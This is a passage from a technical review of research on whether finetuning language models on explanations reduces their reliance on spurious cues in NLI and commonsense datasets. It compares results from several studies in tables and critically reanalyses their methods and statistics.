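| 0.2 | 40% | 91.4 / 86.8 | 94.4 / 89.8 |
| 0.6 | 20% | 85.8 / 82.8 | 90.8 / 90.6 |
| 0.8 | 10% | 84.2 / 87.0 | 88.4 / 89.8 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 81.0 / 86.8 | 83.2 / 91.0 |
| 1.0 | None | 61.4 / 79.8 | 58.8 / 87.6 |

The researchers say finetuning with explanations starts to beat label-only finetuning when the correlation is above 0.8. But in their table, explanations are already ahead at 0.8, so the crossover lies somewhere between 0.6 and 0.8. With weaker cues, label-only finetuning is better, by 4.6 points at a correlation of 0.2.

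A few counterexamples to the cue can improve accuracy as much as a full set of explanations. With 1,000 training examples and a cue that perfectly predicted the label, the label-only model got 61.4% right. Explanations for all 1,000 examples raised this to 79.8%, while including about 50 examples that contradicted the cue raised it to 81.0% without any explanations. Anyone who knows the cue and can find such examples may not need explanations. The case for explanation finetuning is strongest when nobody knows the cue or when the data has no exceptions to it.

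When the cue was perfect, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 4,000 examples lowered the label-only model's accuracy from 61.4% to 58.8%, while the model trained on explanations improved from 79.8% to 87.6%. The content view predicts this result for perfect cues.

The same thing happened in some of the settings where explanations had made little difference. With the present-tense cue in ComVE, label-only accuracy fell from 93.6% to 81.6% as the training set grew, while explanation finetuning reached 94.8%. On SBIC, the same cue lowered label-only accuracy from 78.6% to 65.4%, but accuracy with explanations stayed at about 77%. Davinci seems to have ignored these cues at first only because it had seen too few examples to learn them.

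The comparison between training set sizes is partly confounded. To save money, the researchers went through the 4,000 examples only once, with a changed learning rate, instead of four times as with the 1,000 examples. Both models therefore processed 4,000 examples in total, counting repeats.

### Model size and family

Ludan and colleagues repeated the main experiment on three smaller GPT-3 models and on three models from other families: OPT and BART from Meta, and T5 from Google. The table averages their results over the four tasks, and the last two columns also average over the four main cues. The parameter counts are theirs.

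| Model | Parameters | Change from explanations, no cue (points) | Change from explanations, planted cue (points) | Correlation, label-only / explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Davinci | 175 billion | −1.75 | +6.3 | 0.39 / 0.20 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 13 billion | −5.1 | +8.4 | 0.56 / 0.33 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 6.7 billion | −6.4 | +5.1 | 0.68 / 0.51 |
| GPT-3 Ada | 2.7 billion | −13.2 | +1.8 | 0.73 / 0.61 |
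| OPT | 1.3 billion | −5.4 | +0.5 | 0.49 / 0.30 |
| T5-base | 220 million | −19.0 | −12.3 | 0.49 / 0.31 |
| BART-base | 110 million | −20.9 | −6.2 | 0.66 / 0.50 |

Without a cue, explanations reduce GPT-3's accuracy less as the model gets larger. The researchers suggest that small models write poor explanations, which then make their answers worse. On ComVE, Ada's accuracy fell from 79.2% to 52.4% when it had to explain its answers, which is barely better than guessing.

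The benefit with a cue doesn't grow as steadily with model size. In Ludan and colleagues' tables, Curie's average gain in accuracy is larger than Davinci's, although they report that larger models gain more and that Curie gets 95% of Davinci's gain. One likely reason for Curie's larger gain is that it relied on the cues more when trained on labels alone, which left more for explanations to correct. Larger models need the defense less but can use it better, so the benefit may be greatest at a middle size.

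For T5 and BART, the correlation with the cue fell, but so did accuracy. A model that guesses at random would also have a correlation near zero, so the lower correlation doesn't show that these models learned the task. OPT is a borderline case because its average accuracy hardly changed, with a gain of 6.8 points on ComVE and a loss of 4.3 on e-SNLI. Its learning rate and number of training passes also differed between the two methods on some tasks, which weakens the comparison.

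### Explanations written by the model

Most datasets have no human explanations, and collecting them for every example is expensive. The researchers therefore tested whether GPT-3 could write its own, starting from ten human ones:

1. They started a pool with ten training examples, each with its label and a human explanation.
2. They drew ten examples from the pool and showed them to Davinci, followed by a new training example and its correct label. Davinci wrote an explanation for the new example.
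3. They added the new example and its explanation to the pool.
4. They repeated the last two steps until every training example had an explanation.

As the pool grew, later explanations were increasingly modeled on Davinci's own earlier ones. The researchers used a setting that makes the output more random, so the explanations would vary.

Averaged over the cues, finetuning on these explanations raised accuracy over label-only finetuning by 8.3 points on CREAK and 10.1 on e-SNLI. Human explanations raised it by 10.0 and 13.1 points. The correlation with the cue fell by 0.347 on CREAK and 0.223 on e-SNLI, compared with 0.308 and 0.316 for human explanations.

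This makes the method much cheaper. Davinci wrote the explanations it was then finetuned on, so apart from the labels and the ten human examples, they contained little that the model could not already produce. The benefit may come from making the model use knowledge that label-only finetuning leaves unused, since it can't depend mainly on people teaching the model new facts. The content of the explanations still seems to matter, because swapped explanations kept only about a quarter of the accuracy gain.

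### Limits of the design

The experiment gives good evidence that explanations can reduce reliance on a single strong cue in a small training set. Cues in real datasets are often rarer. In SNLI's training data, for example, every hypothesis that contains "nobody is" is labeled a contradiction, but the phrase is so rare that its correlation with that label is only about 0.08, far below the level at which explanations started to help on e-SNLI. A dataset can have many rare cues like this, and Ludan and colleagues suggest studying cases with several weak cues at once.

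Their results also have no error bars, and some tables give different results for the same setting. With the present-tense cue on e-SNLI, the main table gives 76.0% for label-only finetuning and 86.6% with explanations. Another table gives 85.8% and 88.0%, a gain of 2.2 points instead of 10.6. With the embedding cluster cue, two tables differ by about nine points for each method, but the gain is over 18 points in both. The large average gains on CREAK and e-SNLI are unlikely to be noise, but results for single cues are less certain.

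All four tasks have only two labels, so a model can predict the label just from whether a cue is present. With more labels, a single such cue could at most separate some labels from the rest. OpenAI has retired the GPT-3 models, so nobody can repeat the main experiment exactly.

The researchers did not compare explanation finetuning with other methods for removing spurious cues. They argue that many of those methods require knowing the cue in advance, while theirs does not. The closest they came was an experiment on e-SNLI, where they took label-only models trained on skewed data and put ten ordinary labeled examples before each test question. This raised average accuracy from 71.4% to 79.8%, more than half of the gain from explanation finetuning. Adding explanations to the ten examples raised it only to 74.4%. The ten examples barely helped against the embedding cluster cue, however, and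 choosing them requires data without the planted pattern.

### Later experiments on newer models

Later studies have tested parts of this result on newer models, though none of those below repeats the experiment. The closest, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025), finetuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on yes-or-no logic puzzles. The training puzzles agreed with common sense, so a model could often answer from what sounded plausible instead of working through the logic. One test set swapped the events so that plausibility was no longer a reliable guide.

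On ordinary puzzles, the model got over 99% right whether it had learned to output only the answer or the reasoning steps as well. On the swapped puzzles, the steps raised its accuracy from 61.5% to 70.75% with 100 training examples, and from 58.0% to 74.0% with 90% of the dataset. As with the perfect cues in GPT-3, more data did not make the steps less useful. However, these steps were formal derivations, which determine the answer more strictly than a typical free-text explanation does. The researchers also did not create the cue by filtering, so it came partly from the model's earlier training.

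Gui and Ji also compared the reasoning steps with another remedy, in which a second language model replaced the events in each puzzle with random letters, in both training and testing, so that common sense could not help. With most of the dataset used for training, this raised accuracy on the swapped puzzles to 91.5% without reasoning steps and 93.0% with them. Hiding the cue thus worked much better than adding reasoning steps, but it is only possible if someone knows which part of the input is irrelevant.

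Written reasoning gave no such protection when the model had to produce the reasoning itself. In one experiment, *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about story characters' beliefs. On the dataset with shortcuts, the model scored 95.8% after label-only finetuning and 94.3% after reinforcement learning with written reasoning. On a different dataset of such questions, the two versions scored 34.2% and 35.3%, both below the 43.6% the model scored before training. The second dataset has its own shortcuts, so these scores measure reasoning only roughly. Still, the contrast with the logic puzzles suggests that reasoning text helps when the training data specifies correct steps, and that rewarding only the final answer is not enough.

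Extra computation without words doesn't seem to stop a model from relying on a planted cue either. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) examined Coconut, a method that trains a model to reason in internal vectors instead of written text. The researchers made option C the correct answer to 75% of the multiple-choice training questions. After this training, about 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% after training on the original questions. This comparison is between training sets, not output formats, so it can't show whether a label-only model would have relied on the cue more or less.

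Without a planted cue, training on explanations may not always reduce accuracy. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) finetuned Mistral-7B to rate conversations for naturalness, completeness and relevance. They planted no cue and used 10,000 training examples for each of six datasets. Training on explanations lowered the loss on the ratings in all 18 combinations of dataset and quality, whereas the smaller GPT-3 models had lost accuracy on most tasks. The larger training sets may be one reason for the difference. Another may be that language models produced both the ratings and the explanations, so the two were probably more consistent than human annotations.

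Other researchers have planted cues in the training data of newer models to test different defenses. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, 2025) compared training algorithms, including ordinary finetuning and a method that learns from preferences between answers. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) trained Llama 3 8B to predict the rating of a restaurant review from 0 to 4. They filtered the training data so that reviews mentioning ambiance were always rated 3 or 4 and all others 2 or less, then reversed the pattern in the test set.

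To counter the cue, they added an instruction to each training example telling the model to give higher ratings to reviews that mention ambiance, then left the instruction out at test time. This reduced the pressure on the model to learn the cue as a general rule. The best version recovered most of the accuracy lost to the cue, averaged over at least ten training runs. When the training data had no cue, such instructions did not significantly reduce accuracy, whereas explanations did in the small GPT-3 models. But instructions that named a different feature, such as food or shoe size, worked much worse, so this defense also depends on knowing the cue.

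## Natural cues: two studies that disagree

Natural cues are a harder test for explanation finetuning because a real dataset can contain thousands of them and nobody can list them all in advance. They are also where a defense that doesn't require knowing the cue would be most useful. Two studies tested the method on the natural cues in SNLI, using the human explanations from e-SNLI, and disagreed. One found large gains on almost every test, while the other found small gains when training data was scarce and some harm when it was plentiful.

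The models in both studies gave the label before the explanation, so any effect on the label had to come through the weights.

### Large gains, except on word overlap

In *Prompting for explanations improves Adversarial NLI. Is this true?*, Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues (2023) used explanation finetuning, though they call it "explanation prompting". They rewrote each example as a question, "Is this true and why?", followed by the claim that the premise implies the hypothesis. The model learned to answer with a sentence like "No it is neutral because the person is not necessarily training his horse".

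This format gives the label in two steps, first yes or no and then the exact label. The researchers tested the effect of the extra step by training T0, an 11-billion-parameter relative of T5, on 20,000 e-SNLI examples. The step raised accuracy from 87.2% to 88.4% without explanations and from 90.9% to 91.6% with them. Explanations added more than three points in either format, so most of the gain came from them rather than from the wording of the label.

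For the main experiment, they finetuned six models on a third of e-SNLI and a third of Adversarial NLI, about 237,000 examples in total. The table shows results for the two largest models. Each cell gives accuracy in percent after label-only finetuning, then after explanation finetuning. SNLI Hard is the set of SNLI test examples that Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier got wrong.

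| Test set | T5-3B | T0 |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 91.7 / 95.1 | 91.0 / 91.9 |
| SNLI Hard | 84.0 / 89.7 | 83.0 / 84.5 |
| Adversarial NLI, round 1 | 74.9 / 81.8 | 69.6 / 75.6 |
| Adversarial NLI, round 2 | 58.9 / 72.5 | 53.7 / 60.6 |
| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | 57.9 / 74.8 | 55.0 / 59.9 |
| Counterfactual pairs, edited premise | 69.6 / 83.0 | 66.5 / 69.2 |
| Counterfactual pairs, edited hypothesis | 88.9 / 93.5 | 87.9 / 87.4 |
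| Counterfactual pairs, both kinds | 79.3 / 88.3 | 77.2 / 78.3 |
| HANS, same words | 94.2 / 94.2 | 97.9 / 95.9 |
| HANS, unbroken stretch | 46.3 / 30.3 | 20.5 / 37.9 |
| HANS, complete phrase or clause (constituents) | 38.6 / 17.1 | 24.3 / 53.9 |

T5-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, gained 7 to 17 points on Adversarial NLI and 9 on the counterfactual pairs. It also gained 8 to 18 points on the four parts of NLI Diagnostic, a hand-built test of logic, grammar and common sense. T0 gained less and scored lower than T5-3B on most tests, although it is almost four times as large. Kavumba and colleagues attribute this to memory limits, which forced them to train T0 with shorter inputs and a quarter of the batch size.

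Higher accuracy on hard tests does not have to mean less reliance on cues, because a model that became better at inference in general would improve on them too. One way to tell the two apart is to compare how many of its errors T5-3B got rid of on each kind of example:

| Test examples | Wrong, label-only | Wrong, with explanations | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of e-SNLI | 8.3% | 4.9% | 41% |
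| SNLI Hard | 16.0% | 10.3% | 36% |
| The rest of e-SNLI (estimated) | 4.5% | 2.2% | 50% |
| Counterfactual, edited premise | 30.4% | 17.0% | 44% |
| Counterfactual, edited hypothesis | 11.1% | 6.5% | 41% |

The estimate in the third row assumes that SNLI Hard is about a third of the test set, since the hypothesis-only classifier got 67% right. A model that had only stopped using cues in the hypothesis would improve where those cues mislead, as they do on SNLI Hard and the pairs with an edited premise. It would gain little, or even lose accuracy, where the cues point to the right label. T5-3B's errors fell by roughly two fifths everywhere, and by half on the easy examples. This looks more like a general improvement, though reliance on cues may have fallen as well. Ross and colleagues found something similar across their own models. The effect of explanations on SNLI Hard correlated at 0.888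 with their effect on ordinary accuracy, so a gain on that subset is weak evidence that a model relies less on cues.

The gains on Adversarial NLI may also come from a new spurious cue created by the question format. Nie and colleagues asked their writers for a reason only when an example fooled the model, which happened with fewer than one example in five. Many training examples therefore have no explanation, and for those Kavumba and colleagues shortened the question to "Is this true?". In training, the longer question, which includes the words "and why", therefore indicated that an earlier model had got the label wrong whenever it came with an Adversarial NLI passage. The test sets contain only examples that fooled a model. If the explanation models got the longer question throughout the test, they could have used "and why" as a sign that the obvious answer was probably wrong.

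Some of the scores fit this suspicion. Nie and colleagues found that each round was harder than the last for every type of model they tested, and no model in their main comparison scored above 48.3% on the third round, even after training on all three. T5-small, which has only 60 million parameters, scored 52.5%, 56.4% and 59.1% on the three rounds after explanation finetuning, so it did best on the hardest round. After label-only finetuning, it scored 46.5%, 37.6% and 40.4%. Giving every training example the same question would show whether the suspicion is correct.

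This cue can't have caused the gains on the counterfactual pairs, because every e-SNLI example has an explanation and therefore the same question. T5-3B's accuracy on these pairs also rose from 76.9% to 87.8% when it trained on only 20,000 e-SNLI examples.

HANS is the only test in the study that isolates one kind of cue, and whether explanations help on it depends on the model. The reported scores seem to cover only the half of HANS on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, because T5-small scored 0.0% on all three parts, while always answering "entailment" would score 50% on the whole set. If so, T5-3B wrongly accepted about 83% of the conclusions in the constituent part with explanations and about 61% without them. Explanations lowered the average score over the three parts from 59.7% to 47.2% for T5-3B and from 46.0% to 39.6% for T5-large. But they raised it from 44.9% to 72.6% for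 BART-large, from 49.7% to 58.5% for BART-base and from 47.6% to 62.6% for T0. Kavumba and colleagues do not establish why the models differ.

The way the e-SNLI explanations were written could partly explain why they fail to help on HANS, but not why they helped BART. Camburu and colleagues told workers to justify the parts of an entailed hypothesis that don't appear in the premise. When nearly all of it appears there, little is left to justify, and they noticed that workers often just repeated the sentence. One of the finetuned T0 models did the same, explaining an entailment by stating that two women holding packages is the same as two women holding packages. A model that relies on word overlap could write that as easily as one that understands the sentences, so such explanations are no evidence against the shortcut.

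### Two attempts to measure the cues directly

Kavumba and colleagues also argue more directly, in two ways, that explanations reduce a model's reliance on cues. They first removed the premise from e-SNLI, so any accuracy above chance must come from cues in the hypothesis. The label-only version of T0 scored 63.7% and the explanation version 33.1% (chance is 33.3%). They conclude that the explanation version had not learned to use the cues.

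What this shows depends on when they removed the premise. If they trained the models on full pairs and removed it only for the test, the scores would be evidence about models like those in the main experiment. The paper is ambiguous about this, but in *因果的プロンプトによる NLIの敵対的ロバスト性の強化*, an earlier Japanese version with the same label-only score, Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues (2023) write that the models learned from hypotheses alone. The 63.7% also suggests retraining, since it is close to the 67% of the earlier classifier that was given no premises. The test therefore measured what new models could learn without premises. It doesn't show whether a model given both sentences relies on cues in one of them.

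It is still odd that the explanation version learned nothing from the hypotheses. Perhaps the explanations prevented it from doing so because they mention the premise. In one e-SNLI example, the premise has a couple playing in the tide with their young son, and the hypothesis has the family sitting down for dinner. The explanation is that they cannot do both at once, which nobody could write without reading the premise. As described earlier, a model that saw only hypotheses rarely produced a correct explanation.

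But a label-first model writes the label before the explanation, so it doesn't need a good explanation to get the label right. The loss still rewards it for guessing "contradiction" when it sees "nobody" or "sleeping". A model that learned this well would score around 64% and then write a poor explanation.

The more likely reason is that training went wrong, in which case the model missed the cue without becoming robust to it. Without the premise, most of an explanation is unpredictable, so its loss stays high however long the model trains, and the label contributes only a small part of the total. With 20,000 examples, the label's signal may have been too weak to learn from, as the loss-dilution account would predict. A model that gave every input the same label would score about 33%. Training on unpredictable text does seem able to ruin a model's labels in this setup, since some of the models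 that Kavumba and colleagues trained on irrelevant explanations scored close to 0%.

A better test would keep the premise and use the models from the main experiment. Experimenters could measure how strongly the answer "contradiction" correlates with a word like "nobody" among examples that share the same true label. If explanations reduce reliance on the cue, this correlation should be closer to zero after explanation finetuning.

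The second argument uses a statistic that Gururangan and colleagues had used to find the cues in the first place. For a word *w* in the hypothesis and a label *l*, it is

PPMI(w, l) = max( log [ p(w, l) / (p(w) · p(l)) ], 0 )

where p(w, l) is the probability that the word and the label occur together, and p(w) · p(l) is what that probability would be if they had nothing to do with each other. PPMI stands for positive pointwise mutual information, and "positive" means that negative values count as zero. In the label-only data, "frowning" and "contradiction" had a value of 0.1. In the data with explanations, the value was about 0. Kavumba and colleagues take this to mean that explanations neutralize the cue.

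But adding explanations to a dataset doesn't change its labels. "Frowning" occurs with "contradiction" as often as before, so the association should be the same. The drop probably comes from how they counted. For their figure, they treated each word of the output as a separate label, including "because" and "cannot". They also followed the earlier study in adding 100 to every count, which keeps rare words from looking like strong cues by accident. This adds 300 to a word's total when there are three labels, but hundreds of thousands when there are thousands of output words.

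In an invented example, the hypotheses contain 1,000 different words, and "frowning" occurs 100 times, 80 of them in contradictions. With explanations, each output has ten words, including the label, and the outputs contain 1,000 different words in all. Each cell gives the count before and after adding 100 to the count of every combination of words.

| Count | Labels only | Labels and explanations |
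|---|---|---|
| "Frowning" with "contradiction" | 80 → 180 | 80 → 180 |
| "Frowning" with any output word | 100 → 400 | 1,000 → 101,000 |
| "Contradiction" with any hypothesis word | 200,000 → 300,000 | 200,000 → 300,000 |
| All combinations | 600,000 → 900,000 | 6,000,000 → 106,000,000 |
| Logarithm of the ratio | 0.88 → 0.30 | 0.88 → −0.46 |

Before the adjustment, the association is 0.88 with or without explanations. Afterwards it is positive in one case and negative in the other, and PPMI turns the negative value into zero. The Japanese version keeps negative values, and in it Kavumba and colleagues report that the association becomes negative with explanations. Their exact counts may differ from this example, but the statistic describes only the training data, so it can't show whether a trained model relies on a cue.

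The case that explanations weakened the cues therefore rests on the accuracy scores, and mainly on the counterfactual pairs.

### Help with little data, harm with more

Ross and colleagues designed their study around cues and training set size. They trained more than 700 models from three families, BART, T5 and GPT-2, with 140 to 774 million parameters. Their NLI training sets had between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, and they repeated each run with five random seeds to report standard errors. For explanation finetuning, they included every example both with and without its explanation.

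Their most direct measure of reliance on cues compares the easy and hard subsets of the SNLI test set. To find the cues, they computed a z-score for each word, which measures how far its link to a label exceeds what chance would produce, and kept the words that scored above 2. They also included a feature for whether at least 80% of the words in the hypothesis occur in the premise. This was the strongest cue, with a z-score of 140 for entailment. The next strongest were "for" and "to", which indicate "neutral" because they often introduce a purpose that the premise doesn't mention.

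Cues point to the right label in the easy subset and to a wrong one in the hard subset, so a smaller accuracy gap between the two suggests less reliance on cues. Both subsets come from the same source as the training data, unlike HANS, so unfamiliar sentences can't cause the gap.

The table shows how explanations changed accuracy on the hard subset, in percentage points. "Little change" means less than about 1.3 points.

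| Model | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | +1.4 | −4.5 | −2.8 |
| BART-large | +2.0 | Little change | Little change |
| GPT-2-medium | +3.6 | +1.3 | Little change |
| GPT-2-large | +3.6 | Little change | Little change |
| T5-base | Little change | −2.0 | −1.7 |
| T5-large | Little change | Little change | Little change |

With 1,000 examples, explanations helped the BART and GPT-2 models slightly. BART-large improved most clearly, by 1.8 points on the counterfactual pairs and 1.6 on SNLI Hard, with standard errors of 0.3 and 0.4. GPT-2-medium's gains were mostly within two standard errors of zero.

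With more data, the gains mostly faded, and several models became less robust. At 100,000 examples, the gap between the easy and hard subsets was 8.8 points for BART-base after label-only finetuning, and finetuning with explanations widened it by 4.7 points. GPT-2-large gained on the hard subset at 1,000 examples but lost 2.0 points at 50,000. BART-large was the only model in these two families that did not get worse on the SNLI subsets.

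T5 did not follow the same pattern. Explanations lowered T5-base's accuracy on the hard subset from 2,500 examples onward. For T5-large, they narrowed the gap by about two points at 50,000 examples but lowered accuracy on HANS with less data. Ross and colleagues speculate that pretraining matters. BART learned to restore damaged text and GPT-2 learned to continue text, while their T5 models learned to restore text and then to continue it. They do not know why this would change the effect of explanations.

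Larger models benefited more from explanations than smaller ones of the same family. With 1,000 training examples, explanations narrowed the gap between easy and hard examples by 8.5 points for GPT-2-large and 3.9 for GPT-2-medium, though the second figure has a standard error of 4.0. With plenty of data, explanations hurt BART-base but not BART-large. Across families, size made no noticeable difference.

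The researchers repeated the experiment on commonsense questions with the explanations from ECQA, using 1,000 to 7,598 training questions and ten random seeds. With 1,000 training questions, T5-base gained 3.7 points on the hard questions, but the other gains were about as large as their standard errors. With the full training set, explanations tended to make the smaller models and both T5 models less robust. GPT-2-large instead became more robust, as its gap between easy and hard questions shrank by 5.5 points.

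Ross and colleagues found only 43 cues in this dataset, compared with 3,496 in SNLI, and suggest that explanations therefore had less to correct. Even those 43 may be due to chance. About one unrelated word in 44 gets a z-score above 2 by chance, so a search through 1,900 words with no cues among them would find about 43. The strongest, "fountain", scored only 3.5. The commonsense results may therefore have little to do with spurious cues.

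### What could explain the disagreement

The two studies differ in many details:

| | Kavumba and colleagues | Ross and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 60 million to 11 billion parameters | 140 to 774 million parameters |
| NLI training data | About 237,000 examples from e-SNLI and Adversarial NLI | 1,000 to 100,000 examples from e-SNLI |
| Output | "No it is contradiction because ..." | "contradiction explanation: ..." |
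| Label-only copies of examples | None | One for every example |
| Passes through the data | At most 3 | At most 50, with early stopping |
| Runs per NLI result | 3 | 5 |
| Tests used only here | Adversarial NLI, NLI Diagnostic | Easy and hard subsets, commonsense questions |

However, both studies tested BART-base, BART-large and T5-large, and both used the SNLI test set, SNLI Hard and counterfactual pairs. The next table compares the results for these models. For Ross and colleagues, it shows the results from their largest training sets.

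| Model | Test set | Label-only, Kavumba and colleagues | Their gain from explanations | Label-only, Ross and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | SNLI | 88.7 | +3.4 | 88.4 |
| | SNLI Hard | 78.1 | +6.2 | 77.7 |
| | Counterfactual pairs | 71.3 | +10.0 | 73.1 |
| BART-large | SNLI | 90.4 | +3.4 | 91.3 |
| | SNLI Hard | 81.5 | +3.4 | 82.6 |
| | Counterfactual pairs | 75.7 | +6.6 | 79.1 |
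| T5-large | SNLI | 90.9 | +3.5 | 91.5 |
| | SNLI Hard | 82.1 | +6.6 | 83.1 |
| | Counterfactual pairs | 77.1 | +10.2 | 80.2 |

Explanations changed the scores in Ross and colleagues' study by less than a point in all nine rows. The two studies had similar label-only scores, within about one point on SNLI and SNLI Hard and within 3.4 points on the counterfactual pairs. Their results differ in how much explanations changed those scores.

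Model size can't explain the disagreement between the studies, because the disagreement appears within the same three models. The order of the output can't explain it either, since it was the same in both studies, and neither can the choice of tests.

The amount of training data doesn't explain the disagreement either. Ross and colleagues found harm with large training sets, but Kavumba and colleagues found gains with a larger one. Their set may have been even larger than reported, because the Japanese version of their paper has the same results but describes the training data as three quarters of e-SNLI and all of Adversarial NLI, which would be about 575,000 examples. More data reduced the benefit in both studies, though it led to harm only in Ross and colleagues' study. In Kavumba and colleagues' study, BART-base gained 18.1 points on the counterfactual pairs with 20,000 examples, compared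 with 10.0 in the main experiment.

The two studies also partly agree on HANS. Ross and colleagues report accuracy on the whole set, which makes changes look smaller because the shortcut gives the right answer on half of it. In their results, explanations lowered T5-large's accuracy by 1 to 3 points with up to 10,000 examples and raised BART-large's by 2.4 points with 100,000. Kavumba and colleagues found changes in the same directions. For BART-base, the two studies found opposite effects.

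The two studies disagree on whether explanations help the larger models in a family more. They did in one study, but in the other T5-small gained 14.8 points on the counterfactual pairs and T5-3B gained only 9.0.

The remaining possible explanation for the disagreement is the training recipe. Ross and colleagues included a label-only copy of each example, which may have kept their models close to ordinary label-only finetuning and reduced any effect of explanations. But the copies improved results in their early experiments, so leaving them out probably would not produce large gains.

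The wording of the examples seems less important. The yes-or-no step added about a point for T0, and five ways of asking the question gave T5-3B nearly the same gain. Training on Adversarial NLI can't be essential, since the gains also appeared with e-SNLI alone.

Training length could explain part of the difference. Ross and colleagues trained their models until validation accuracy stopped improving and tuned the learning rate separately for each method and training set size. The other study stopped after at most three passes. If label-only models need longer to reach their best accuracy, a short run exaggerates the benefit of explanations. BART-large's label-only score on the counterfactual pairs was 3.4 points lower in the study with shorter runs, despite its larger training set. Some of that study's label-only runs with 20,000 examples also failed to train properly. BART-large averaged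 88.6% on e-SNLI with one wording of the question and 59.1% with another, while the explanation versions stayed above 93%. But a weak baseline can't account for the whole difference, because the explanation models scored much higher than any model in Ross and colleagues' study.

T5's earlier training is a further complication. According to Ross and colleagues, the standard T5 models had trained on all of SNLI before their release, so the team used versions that had not. If Kavumba and colleagues used the standard models, their T5 models had already learned the labels, and the explanations were the only new information in the e-SNLI examples. But BART had not trained on SNLI before its release, and it gained almost as much.

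The large gains are also hard to reconcile with other results. Camburu and colleagues found no gain in ordinary accuracy from explanations, and Ross and colleagues never found one above 1.4 points on SNLI. BART-base with explanations scored 92.1% on SNLI, close to the 92.9% scored by a much larger RoBERTa model that Nie and colleagues trained on SNLI and other datasets. The result may be right, but it should be replicated before anyone relies on it. Both teams have published their code, so the easiest check would be to train BART-base on the same 100,000 e-SNLI examples with each team's recipe and then change one part of the recipe at a time, starting with the label-only copies and the length of training.

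For now, the smaller effects are the safer guide for label-first finetuning on natural cues, because the study that found them ran more repetitions, reported standard errors and tuned each method separately. Anyone using the method with a large training set should expect little protection and check for word overlap in particular, especially with T5.

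## Content or extra supervision: what the control experiments show

Comparing models trained with and without explanations shows whether explanations help, but can't decide between the four views. Control experiments can do more, because they damage the explanations in ways that leave different things intact:

| Added text | Does it fit the input? | Does it give away the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped explanation from an example with the same label | No | Yes |
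| Swapped explanation from any example | No | No |
| Scrambled explanation | The words do | Often |
| A few key words from the explanation | Yes | Often |
| Random words | No | No |
| Filler tokens | No | No |

### Swapped explanations with a planted cue

Ludan and colleagues tested swapped explanations on CREAK and e-SNLI, the two tasks where explanations had helped GPT-3 most. They gave each training example the explanation from another example with the same label, so a true claim about the Liberty Bell might come with the explanation for a true claim about a film. Swapping preserves the vocabulary, grammar, average length and output order. The table shows accuracy after finetuning on labels alone, with valid explanations, and with swapped explanations.

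| | CREAK | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| No planted cue | 84.2 / 85.0 / 86.2 | 91.6 / 89.2 / 90.0 |
| Length | 60.4 / 80.2 / 67.6 | 69.8 / 76.2 / 72.2 |
| Present tense | 74.6 / 80.2 / 75.4 | 85.8 / 88.0 / 80.2 |
| Embedding cluster | 69.2 / 78.6 / 74.8 | 70.6 / 88.6 / 77.4 |
| Average with a cue | 68.1 / 79.7 / 72.6 | 75.4 / 84.3 / 76.6 |

With a planted cue, valid explanations raised accuracy by an average of 10.25 points and swapped explanations by 2.85, so nearly three quarters of the gain depended on explanations that fit the input. Without a cue, swapped explanations did about as well as valid ones. The fit mattered when there was a cue to resist, as the content view predicts.

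The size of the remainder is uncertain because it depends heavily on the present-tense cue in e-SNLI, where swapped explanations appear to have lowered accuracy by 5.6 points. That drop is measured from a label-only accuracy of 85.8%, but the main results give 76.0% for the same setting. With the lower figure, the average gain from swapped explanations would be 4.5 points, and they would have kept nearly two fifths of the benefit instead of a quarter.

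Swapping within a label also leaves a good deal of information in place. Some CREAK explanations open with the word "False", and e-SNLI explanations for pairs without entailment often point out that something "cannot" or does "not necessarily" follow. After the swap, the explanation *e* depends on the input *x* only through the label *y*:

p(e | x) = Σ p(y | x) · p(e | y)

where the sum runs over the possible labels. To write a fitting explanation, the model in effect has to choose a label first, and the words that follow then give it more training on that choice. So the test removes the explanation's relevance to the input but not its information about the label.

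A perfect cue predicts the label exactly as well as the task rule does, so it predicts these explanations equally well. With ten swapped explanations, the earlier calculation would give odds of 1 to 1 instead of 1,024 to 1 in favor of the task rule. The gain of 2.85 points, if real, must come from something else, perhaps the reduced weight of the label, the extra tokens before the label, or what the model still learns from swapped explanations about the kind of reason that settles such a claim.

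Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning*, swapped outputs between training examples to find which words a model could still learn to predict. They finetuned a model on a small set of these shuffled tool-use examples, then compared its loss on each token with the original model's. Stock phrases such as "based on the user's request" became easier to predict, but words specific to one example did not, because they no longer matched their inputs. They then trained on properly matched examples and gave the specific words more weight when their loss was higher than that of the stock phrases. This raised the average score of Llama 3 8B on four benchmarks from 52.5 to 59.3. If explanations for classifiers work similarly, swapping them between examples spoils the specific words, which are the more useful part.

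### A misleading average

By accuracy, then, swapped explanations did much worse than valid ones. The printed correlations with the cue suggest the opposite. On CREAK, the average was 0.253 with valid explanations and only 0.116 with swapped ones, as if irrelevant explanations were the better defense. The separate cues show why:

| Task and training | Length | Present tense | Embedding cluster | Average | Average ignoring signs |
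|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREAK, label-only | 0.847 | 0.305 | 0.563 | 0.572 | 0.572 |
| CREAK, valid | 0.325 | 0.146 | 0.288 | 0.253 | 0.253 |
| CREAK, swapped | 0.457 | 0.319 | −0.427 | 0.116 | 0.401 |
| e-SNLI, label-only | 0.467 | 0.217 | 0.595 | 0.426 | 0.426 |
| e-SNLI, valid | 0.291 | 0.143 | 0.141 | 0.192 | 0.192 |
| e-SNLI, swapped | 0.382 | 0.322 | −0.303 | 0.134 | 0.336 |

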